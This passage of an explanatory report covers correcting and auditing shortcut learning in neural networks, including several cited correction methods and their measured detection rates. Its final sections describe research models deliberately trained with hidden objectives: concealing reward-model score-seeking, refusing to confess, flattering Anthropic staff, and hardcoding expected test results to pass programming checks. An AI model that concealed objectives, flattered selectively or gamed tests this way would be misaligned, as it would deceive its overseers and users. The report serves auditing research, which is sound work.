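The last column shows that models can learn the same shortcuts from all of these datasets, so using them can also raise a model's score on an outside test. But shared shortcuts do not fully explain why some datasets were poor tests. Models learned the shortcuts almost five times as strongly from TriviaQA as from SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affects the scores more than the shortcuts do. With only ten models, the exact correlations are uncertain,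 although the gap between the best and worst test sets is large.

An auditor should therefore check whether the suspected shortcut would give wrong answers on the outside test set. For the COVID-19 classifiers, a suitable set would contain X-rays from the same hospitals of patients with and without the disease, with the same side markers and positioning. The auditor could still miss a shortcut based on patients' sex unless the set was also balanced by sex.

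## Correcting a model without its training data

Once an auditor has confirmed a shortcut, the surest correction is to retrain the model without the suspect data. Retraining a foundation model requires the closed corpus and can cost millions of dollars. Researchers have developed cheaper corrections that start from a person's judgement of an explanation. None requires the pretraining corpus, but most still require some examples in which the shortcut appears.

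| Correction | What a person contributes | Data needed | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise reliance on marked regions | Marks on the irrelevant parts of the input | Labelled examples that contain the shortcut | Yes |
| Add altered copies of examples | The same marks | The same examples | Yes |
| Suppress a direction in the activations | Sorts examples into those with and without the cue | Some examples of each kind | Not in the simplest version |
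| Prune what clean examples do not use | Confirms that the explanations look right | Clean examples only | No |
| Remove internal features by hand | Judges which features are irrelevant | Labelled examples and a sparse autoencoder | Optional |

All of these methods require the model's weights, except fine-tuning (for instance, on altered copies), which some developers let customers do without giving them the weights.

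### A loop of explanation and feedback

In explanatory interactive learning, people correct a model by giving feedback on its explanations. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe it as a loop of four steps:

1. *Select* an example, either at random or because the model is unsure about it.
2. *Explain* the model's prediction, usually with a heatmap.
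3. *Obtain* feedback. A person corrects the label if it is wrong and marks any part of the input that should not have mattered.
4. *Revise* the model by training it on the examples with feedback.

The loop continues until the model is good enough or the person runs out of time. Feedback on labels alone would not be enough, because a horse classifier that relies on a source tag labels the tagged photographs correctly, and someone who sees only its answers has nothing to correct.

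### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such marks into a term of the training loss. For example n, let yₙₖ be 1 for the correct class k and 0 for the others, and let ŷₙₖ be the probability that the model assigns to class k. Aₙᵢ is 1 if a person has marked part i of the input as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises:

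loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the last keeps the weights θ small. The middle term penalises the model if its log-probabilities change quickly with a marked part of the input. Suppose a person has marked the water in a photograph of a bird, and the gradient of the log-probabilities is 3 for the water and 2 for the bird's bill. The middle term is then 9λ₁, and the bill adds nothing to it because it is unmarked. Lowering the gradient for the water to 1 reduces the term to λ₁.

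Developers usually choose a value such as λ₁ by measuring accuracy on held-out data. This does not work here, because a model that keeps the shortcut scores higher on held-out data with the same spurious correlation. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit. In the test images, it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they marked the square in every training image, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as this type of network achieves on digits without squares.

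A person may not have to mark every image. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, two rules fitted the labels equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels used by that rule made the network learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some.

Ross and colleagues also tried the method without a person's marks. They trained a network, automatically marked the inputs with the largest gradients, and trained another network to avoid them. They repeated this to produce several networks that use different cues, so that an expert could choose among them. On the digits, the second network reached normal accuracy, although later ones sometimes used the squares again.

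### Six ways to use the same marks

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on digits and clothing with the same kind of grey squares, and on ISIC 2019, the benchmark of skin photographs. Some of the skin photographs show a coloured patch next to the lesion. The researchers knew where the squares and patches were, so they generated the marks automatically, for every training image. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

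| Method | Use of the marks | Digits | Clothing | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | Penalises input gradients, as in the loss above | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | Penalises GradCAM heatmaps | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | Penalises explanations from influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | Penalises another kind of attribution | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
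| HINT | Rewards attention to relevant regions | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| CE | Adds copies with the marked region randomised | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Trained without squares | None | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

Every method removed most of the damage on digits, but HINT did not help at all on clothing. HINT is the only method here that relies on people to identify right reasons instead of wrong ones. Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, who introduced RRR-G in 2020, had pointed out that people often find a wrong reason easier to name than a right one.

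No method improved accuracy on skin photographs. The researchers had removed images with the known patches from the test set, so they could not tell directly from accuracy whether a corrected network still responded to a patch. They also measured how much of the irrelevant region an explanation highlighted. On the skin photographs, RRR reduced this share from 33.2% to 16.6% when the explanations were computed with input gradients.

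That measure is too favourable when it uses the same explanation technique as the correction. On digits, RRR lowered the highlighted share of the square from 23.1% to zero as measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME, which explains a prediction by altering parts of the input. Training may partly have taught the network to produce clean gradients. A safer check is to change the square and see whether the prediction changes.

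RRR needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the squares, while CE needed considerably more. CE also depended on accurate marks. When the marks covered only half of each square, CE gained 6.7 percentage points on digits instead of 20, because its altered copies still contained the other half. With the same partial marks, RRR gained almost as much as with complete ones.

As a control, Friedrich and colleagues marked a region that contained neither the square nor the digit. Such marks should make no difference, but CDEP still gained 17.8 points on digits, compared with 18.2 for correct marks. Its improvement is therefore weak evidence that the feedback helped. RBR lost 22.1 points with the same marks, so careless feedback could make a model much worse.

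People who receive a finished model need to correct it after training. In another experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks normally for 50 passes over the data and only then switched on the correction. Four of the six methods, all but CDEP and RBR, still recovered the lost accuracy. But the networks were small, and the researchers leave large pretrained models to future work. A hospital could use such a method on shortcuts in its own fine-tuning data, but it could not mark a cue that appeared only in the foundation model's closed corpus.

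### Suppressing a direction

Marks work poorly for a cue with no fixed place in the image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation, which represents the cue as a direction in the network's activations. The method first groups heatmaps with an extended version of SpRAy to find images with and without the cue. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups' activations at one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v.

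The simplest version of the method leaves the network's weights alone. It inserts a step that moves every activation x along v to the position of an average clean example z:

x′ = x − v (v · (x − z))

In the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder, the signature direction was (0.6, 0.8). If z is (1, 0.5), it has a value of 1 along that direction, while an image with activations (3, 4) has a value of 5. The correction subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) from the image's activations and leaves (0.6, 0.8), which also has a value of 1.

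This is the right result if the activations came from a signature. But (3, 4) could also come from a lot of water and a large bill, and the correction would then remove most of the evidence for the bird. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the method's strong assumption that the network encodes everything else at right angles to v. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) tried a related correction, which subtracts the contribution of a whole group of directions from the prediction. The directions associated with a shortcut still carried some legitimate evidence, especially against the class.

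The other version of Class Artifact Compensation trains the network further. Anders and colleagues add the cue to examples of *all* classes, so that it no longer predicts any of them. This requires labelled examples, but an ordinary collection will do as long as the user can add the cue. They tried it on ImageNet with 100 classes and ten passes over the data. With a jigsaw pattern pasted onto every test image, a normally fine-tuned network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network's recovered to about 50%. The correction made little difference for a watermark on garbage trucks, but the watermark had barely affected the network before correction.

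The researchers found much larger improvements for all four cues when they added the direction v to the activations instead of pasting the cue into the image. However, they also used v to create the test, so the result shows only that the network had learned to ignore v. For the class "ocarina", the heatmaps suggested that v did not fully represent the coloured pattern it was meant to capture. The best layer also varied by cue, from the input for a simple pattern to a deep layer for a mannequin's head.

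An outside user could make the examples needed by pasting a known logo into their own photographs. Both versions therefore work without the original data, but the user has to know which cue to paste.

### Pruning what clean examples do not use

In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) consider a user who has received a model without its training data and does not know which cue it relies on. The user's own examples contain no trace of the shortcut, so the model's predictions on them are correct and the explanations look sensible.

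Their method weakens whatever the clean examples do not activate. Consider one weight w that passes on the activation a of a neuron. The method looks for a new weight that changes the explanations of the clean examples as little as possible but also makes the model less sensitive in general. In a simplified form, it minimises:

E[a²] (w − w_old)² + λw²

E[a²] is the average squared activation over the clean examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

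w = c × w_old, where c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

Suppose λ is 0.1. A neuron that responds to horses has an average squared activation of 4 on the user's horse photographs, so it keeps 98% of its influence. None of the photographs has a source tag, so a neuron that responds to source tags has an average of only 0.01 and keeps 9%. A tag in a later photograph will therefore have much less effect on the prediction.

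One neuron may respond to both horses and tags, so the researchers usually apply the rule to combinations of neurons. They use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the clean examples vary most, then weaken the other directions.

The user cannot measure how much pruning is needed to remove an unknown shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues recommend the strongest pruning that keeps the loss of accuracy on the clean examples within a set limit, between 1% and 5%. In most of their experiments, they used 700 correctly classified examples per class and a limit of 5%.

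For the clearest test, they fine-tuned DistilBERT to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. They added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to 25% of the positive training reviews, and then pruned the model with 2,000 reviews that did not contain it:

| Model | Accuracy on normal reviews | Accuracy with the sentence added to all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 50.0% |
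| Pruned | 90.1% | 88.8% |

The pruning lowered accuracy on normal reviews by 2.3 percentage points and recovered nearly all the accuracy on the altered ones. The shortcut arose because the tokenizer splits "unrefined" into pieces that include "fine", a word the model already associated with praise. When the researchers left "unrefined" out of the sentence, the model did not learn the shortcut.

Results on images were less consistent. On skin photographs with an added coloured patch, pruning raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points but did not remove the patch's effect. Fine-tuning all layers on the clean photographs barely changed accuracy with the patch, so training on data that lack a cue does not necessarily stop a model from using it. For mountain bikes with a grey frame, neither pruning nor any of the alternatives helped.

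### Abilities that pruning can remove

The method cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful ability that the clean examples do not require. In one experiment, Linhardt and colleagues pruned a blond-hair classifier using 200 photographs of people with blond hair and 200 of people without. Shirt collars had made the original classifier less likely to label a person blond. After pruning, this effect was much weaker, and the classifier recognized more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing ties.

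But it found fewer in blurred photographs and among people wearing hats. When the hair is hard to see, a classifier can do better by using weaker clues, and pruning had removed some of these. Small samples increase this risk. With only 25 clean examples per class, pruning often still protected the model against the shortcut, but accuracy on normal images tended to fall.

For a hospital, the risk would be greatest for rare conditions. If its clean sample included no scans of an unusual form of pneumonia, pruning could weaken the model's response to that form without lowering accuracy on the sample. The user should therefore collect examples of every case the model has to handle, including rare ones.

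### Removing features from a language model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method designed for cases where the training data contain no counterexamples to a shortcut. They trained a classifier to recognise a person's profession, such as professor or nurse, from text. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well by detecting either one.

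The researchers used sparse autoencoders to divide the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into features. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. A person then inspected the features with the largest effects and decided which were irrelevant to the profession. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of irrelevant features. The researchers then set the rejected features to zero.

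They tested the result on balanced data, where gender says nothing about the profession:

| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, a reference for the best result to expect | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

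The original classifier mostly recognised gender. After the person's corrections and retraining, it performed almost as well as the oracle. Statistics on the training labels could not have shown whether gender was the intended task, so the person supplied that information by judging the features.

The experiment also favoured the method because anyone can tell that a pronoun is irrelevant to a profession, whereas dermatologists could not always decide whether skin grooves or brown spots were legitimate evidence. The autoencoders failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a person who reads feature labels cannot judge a cue in that remainder. To use the method on a larger model, someone must first train or obtain autoencoders for it, which Marks and colleagues consider the main obstacle to scaling up.

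### When one shortcut replaces another

All these corrections target a limited number of cues, and real data usually contain more. Suppose a network is trained to classify photographs of birds. The background predicts the label in 95% of the training images, a signature in 93%, and the bird's shape, as far as the network can recognise it, in 90%. If a developer penalises the use of the background and retrains the network, the signature becomes the best remaining cue, and the network may learn to rely on it instead of the shape.

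Researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole effect, after the arcade game, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with documenting it in 2023. The paper is about corrections that edit the suspected cue, for example by replacing a background or removing a watermark. Developers increasingly use generative models to make these edits, but any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

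A standard evaluation can miss a corrected model's switch from one shortcut to another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that researchers usually test whether the model avoids the *known* shortcut, which does not show that it now uses relevant features. The SHIFT experiment has the same limit because it measured only gender and profession.

Correcting several shortcuts at once helps only partly. *MiMu* (2025), a method for transformers with more than one shortcut, aims to reduce the shortcuts' influence rather than eliminate it. The paper suggests that a single word or pixel may carry information about several shortcuts, and it describes the effect of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

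One way to keep a model from learning a new shortcut is to avoid further training. Linhardt and colleagues note that their pruning can only make a model less sensitive, so the model cannot learn a new shortcut from the user's small dataset. The simplest version of Class Artifact Compensation also leaves the other weights unchanged. But an old shortcut can still gain in relative importance. If the background contributes 3 to a model's score, the signature 2 and the bird 1, removing the background leaves the signature as the largest contribution, twice the bird's. Pruning would also weaken the model's response to the signature if the clean examples contained no signatures, but would preserve it if they did.

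The other reply is to repeat the inspection after each correction. When Friedrich and colleagues used RRR to correct a model's reliance on coloured patches in skin photographs, the new heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some images. The researchers had known only about the patches, so the first correction helped them find the next problem, which is how the loop should work. A person therefore has to plan for several rounds without knowing how many there will be.

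No automatic procedure can always determine which features will remain reliable. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that two causal explanations can produce exactly the same training data even though a different feature remains reliable under each. Choosing between them requires information from outside the data, such as an edit that should not change the label or an expert's judgement.

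### Repairing each application separately

Correcting one downstream model does not change the foundation model. If fifty hospitals build classifiers on a foundation model that responds strongly to text on X-rays, correcting one classifier leaves the other forty-nine unchanged. Each hospital would have to find the problem, assess it and test its own repair.

Repairing the foundation model once would take less work. Kauffmann and colleagues did this when they removed text-responsive feature maps from CLIP. But whoever makes the repair is deciding for every future user that the feature is irrelevant, and some users may need it. For example, a hospital that checks side markers needs a model that can read them. Pruning a foundation model with one hospital's clean scans would be worse, because it could weaken abilities that only other users need.

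A reasonable compromise is to share the diagnosis and let each user decide whether to correct the model. Someone who has found the direction for text in a public model could publish it, along with the layer and a set of test images. Other users of the same weights could then apply the correction if text is irrelevant to their task. If fine-tuning has changed earlier layers, the direction might no longer represent text, and the correction would fail.

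Even a repair to the foundation model may not last. If text in a hospital's own scans correlates with the label, fine-tuning on those scans could teach the model to use the text again. The hospital should therefore test the finished classifier even if the developer has already repaired the foundation model.

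## How often inspection misses a shortcut

When an inspection finds no shortcut, either the model has none or the method missed one. To judge which is more likely, an auditor needs to know how often the method misses a shortcut and how often it flags a model that has none. Researchers can measure both rates by planting shortcuts in some models and not in others, then having people or software inspect them.

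### The value of a clean result

Suppose that 30% of the models of a certain kind have a serious shortcut, and that an inspection misses 40% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. For 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Nothing found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a shortcut | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound models | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

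Of the 750 models with a clean result, 120 have a shortcut, which is 16%. The inspection has roughly halved the risk, but about one in six of the models it clears is still faulty. In general, for a prior probability π, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate a:

P(shortcut | nothing found) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − a))

False alarms also make a clean result less informative. If the same inspection flagged half of all sound models, only 350 sound models would get a clean result, and a model with a clean result would have a 26% chance of having a shortcut.

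The prior probability of a shortcut matters just as much, and nobody knows it for foundation models. It could be well above 30%, since Dreyer and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier used spurious or background concepts for all 26 further classes they examined. If the prior were 60%, a clean result from the original inspection would still leave a 40% probability of a shortcut.

A second inspection method helps only if it can catch shortcuts that the first misses. If the two methods' errors are independent, two clean results lower the probability of a shortcut from 30% to about 8%. If both methods always give the same result, the probability stays at 16%, where the first clean result left it. Two kinds of heatmap may well miss the same shortcuts.

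### Building a trial

To plant a shortcut, researchers add an artefact to the training examples of one class, the target class, and train a model on the altered data. They then have to check that the model uses the artefact. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures this with a spurious score. The score is the share of artefact-free images, initially assigned to other classes, that the model moves into the target class when the artefact is added.

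For example, a model might be trained on hand X-rays in which every image of a child before puberty includes a hospital tag. If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of other age groups makes the model label 180 of them "pre-puberty", its spurious score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and artefact. These strict limits make it clear which models rely on a shortcut, but they leave out weaker shortcuts, such as the logo that lowered CLIP's accuracy on trucks by 4.5 percentage points.

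Language models need a similar check. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three demographic shortcuts in models that answer medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. For each, they wrote pairs of case descriptions that differed only in whether the demographic feature appeared. A model with the first shortcut should choose arthritis often when the patient is a woman and rarely otherwise, so a model that chose it for everybody would not have learned the shortcut.

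The auditors must not know which shortcut the researchers planted, or whether they planted one at all. Otherwise the trial measures how well a method confirms a suspicion, which is easier than finding an unknown shortcut. The trial must also include models without shortcuts, to reveal whether a method misses no shortcuts only because it flags every model.

### Heatmaps of sound and faulty models

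Adebayo and colleagues planted three artefacts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the researchers classed the blur as non-visible. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods produced heatmaps. TCAV, a concept method, measured how much predictions of a class depended on a concept the user defined with example images. Influence functions ranked the training images by their effect on a prediction.

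For the heatmaps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical, values of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity, and values above 0.75 mean high similarity. They made three comparisons:

- *Known-signal detection* compares a faulty model's heatmap for an image with the artefact to an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the heatmaps of a faulty and a sound model for an image without the artefact. A high value is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would warn the auditor.
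- *False alarm* compares the heatmaps of a sound and a faulty model for an image with the artefact. A high value is bad. In a variant, the researchers compared the sound model's heatmap with the ideal map.

The ideal map is the same for both models, so it shows how well a heatmap separates them. These are the similarities to the ideal map for the hospital tag:

| Method | Bone age, faulty | Bone age, sound | Knee, faulty | Knee, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
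|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but also when a model did not. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the sound model than for the faulty one. A highlighted tag would therefore have given an auditor almost no reason to believe that the model used it.

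Guided Backpropagation matched the tag best in faulty models, but it also did so in sound ones. This fits its earlier failure in the sanity checks on heatmaps.

For images without the tag, the bone-age heatmaps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. The lower values mean that the heatmaps differed, but the differences did not point to the tag, which was absent from the images. An auditor would also have only one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and when the corpus is closed would usually be testing it on clean images of their own.

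None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even in images that contained it. Zhou and colleagues had also found such methods ineffective at detecting non-visible artefacts in 2021, as Adebayo and colleagues note.

### Concepts, training images and a blinded study

TCAV was less prone to false alarms. When the researchers tested for each artefact by name, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also ran TCAV with only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, as someone unaware of the artefact would. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models. With so few concepts, the test could have missed a small difference, but an auditor would have had little to notice.

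Influence functions responded to all three artefacts, including the blur. For a test image with an artefact, more of the training images ranked as most influential also contained that artefact when the model was faulty than when it was not. But the auditor has to choose such a test image and needs access to the training data.

The researchers then tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and told a random half-group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw predictions of a dog-breed model with one kind of explanation or none, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend releasing it. The median ratings were:

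| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew what to look for and had TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty model. Those who did not know what to look for, but had heatmaps or TCAV scores, gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a neutral 3. The explanations may have made them a little more cautious, but a neutral rating is unlikely to stop a release. Specialists might do better, particularly on medical images, where they know what should matter.

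### Why some inspections succeed

These results seem to conflict with the many published cases in which explanations exposed a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to prior knowledge, since in most of the successful studies the researchers already knew or suspected the spurious signal. They recommend using heatmaps to confirm a suspected signal that is visible, testing images that contain it and computing the heatmap for the class it accompanies.

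Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Lapuschkin and colleagues found a source tag on horse photographs that other users of the benchmark had not noticed. But the tag was common in their images and easy to recognise as irrelevant, and grouping the heatmaps revealed a pattern where single images showed only an oddity. The team also confirmed the shortcut by editing the images, which guarded against the kind of false alarm in the table above.

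Without these advantages, the search is much harder. A blurred background, for example, has no outline that a person could recognise. Published successes are also a poor guide to the miss rate, because researchers can only write about natural shortcuts that somebody has found.

### A planted shortcut in brain signals

Once an auditor suspects a particular shortcut, a direct test for it can be very sensitive. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tested foundation models for EEG and ECG, which record the electrical activity of the brain and the heart. An EEG measures voltages relative to a reference, such as one electrode or the average of all of them, and the choice of reference changes the signal but not the patient's condition. If one hospital uses a particular reference and also treats most of the abnormal cases, a classifier can use the reference as a shortcut.

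The researchers had three versions of each EEG recording, each with a different reference. They trained an "exposed" classifier on data in which one reference tended to accompany an abnormal diagnosis, and a control classifier on data in which reference and diagnosis were unrelated. Both classifiers used representations from the same frozen foundation model.

To test for reliance, they kept the recordings and classifiers fixed and changed only how much each recording counted. Suppose a test set contains 100 recordings for each combination of two references and two diagnoses. Giving a weight of 1.6 to the combinations that were common in training and 0.4 to the other two reproduces a strong link between reference and diagnosis. Swapping the weights reverses the link without changing how common each reference or diagnosis is. The measure of reliance compares the resulting losses in AUC:

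G = (AUC aligned − AUC reversed) for the exposed classifier − (AUC aligned − AUC reversed) for the control

G was 0.197 for models trained only on the diagnostic task and 0.225 for models also trained to reconstruct the signal. Changing a recording's reference reversed the exposed classifier's decision in 44.5% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the control. Removing the two directions in the representation that distinguished the three references brought G to almost zero and changed ordinary accuracy by less than 0.002 in AUC for the models trained with reconstruction. Removing random directions had no such effect.

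The audit recovered and corrected the planted dependency, but Mussabayeva and colleagues already suspected the reference before they began. The result is evidence that an audit can confirm a suspected shortcut, but it gives no miss rate for a search that starts without one.

They also examined two measurements often used instead of such a test: how easily a probe can recover a recording's source from the representation, and how well a model performs on data from new sources. On one group of EEG datasets, the models from which the source was easiest to recover tended to perform worst on new sources. On an ECG dataset, the model from which it was hardest to recover performed worst, while two from which it was easiest did well. So neither measurement could predict the other, and neither showed whether a classifier used the source.

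In a comparison of two ECG models, a probe identified which of two devices made a recording more easily from ECGFounder's representations than from CLEF-Small's, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.90 among patients with the same diagnosis. But the classifier built on CLEF-Small relied more on device-related information than the one built on ECGFounder, with a G of 0.060 compared with 0.023. The researchers could remove most of ECGFounder's reliance with little loss of AUC. For CLEF-Small, the same correction lowered the AUC by 0.039, which exceeded their limit of 0.01, so they rejected it. The devices also differed in their patients and years of use, so these results do not isolate an effect of the hardware.

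This kind of test needs the foundation model's representations and a set of recordings with known diagnoses and sources. It does not need the model's training data, so it is practical for a hospital that suspects a particular shortcut.

### A game with a hidden objective

Language models allow a more open search, because an auditor can question them about anything. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They had trained the model to seek high scores from a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. This objective resembles a shortcut because the model pursues high scores instead of the answer quality that the scores should measure.

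*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one way teams found it, which was to inspect the active features of a sparse autoencoder. But sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques in the game, so the result does not show that internal features can replace the training data. Three successes in four attempts are also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams audited the same model.

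Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents, which can start fresh each time.

### Detection rates in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model in one of two ways not to confess.

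The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the model under test and usually had one other tool, but it never had access to the training data. At the end, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool in addition to chat | Access | Behaviour found |
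|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs only | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Outputs only | 30.9% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | Outputs only | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | Outputs only | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | Outputs only | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Weights as well | 22.3% |

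The three best tools work by collecting many varied outputs at once. They do not read the model's activations, but they require control over the prompt format, which some commercial services do not offer. When the agent had to write the individual prompts for these techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The five tools that used the weights helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average detection rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

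In the behaviour closest to a shortcut, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and no tool based on the weights helped. But when the researchers had the model write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The messages partly made up for the missing training data by showing what kind of user the model had been trained on.

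The agent sometimes missed a behaviour even when it had a useful clue. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An experienced programmer might have understood the clue, so part of the miss rate is due to the auditor rather than the tool.

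Detection was worst for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, averaging 22.2% across tools. At that rate, with the 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier calculation, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault only from 30% to 27%. At the best tool's overall detection rate of 58.0%, a clean result lowers it to 17%. The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption, because AuditBench measures whether one of ten guesses was correct, not how often an agent reports a fault in a sound model. An auditor who had to follow up ten guesses per model could face many false alarms.

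### Planted and natural shortcuts

Detection rates for planted behaviours apply to natural shortcuts only if the two are about equally hard to find. Szablewski and colleagues showed that the same planted behaviour can be easy or hard to find, depending on how researchers plant it. They trained small language models to state false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

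One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the behaviour being correctly identified in 41.1% of cases for models trained directly on it. The rate was 16.3% for "student" models, which the researchers trained on the answers of the first models. They suspect that direct training often leaves traces of an unnatural writing style, which the students do not inherit. In another variant, they worked the behaviour into the data of an ordinary training stage, which is closer to how a natural fault arises, and the rate was 10.8%.

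Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data had no consistent effect on the oracles' accuracy. When Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each, accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. Minder and colleagues, however, had found that adding unrelated text weakened the trace of narrow fine-tuning. The best results generally required comparing the model with its version from before fine-tuning, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have.

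Training a hidden behaviour into a model carelessly can also make the behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. Some had lost much of their general ability to converse, and one that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A method's failure on a damaged model may therefore be weak evidence of how it would work on an undamaged one.

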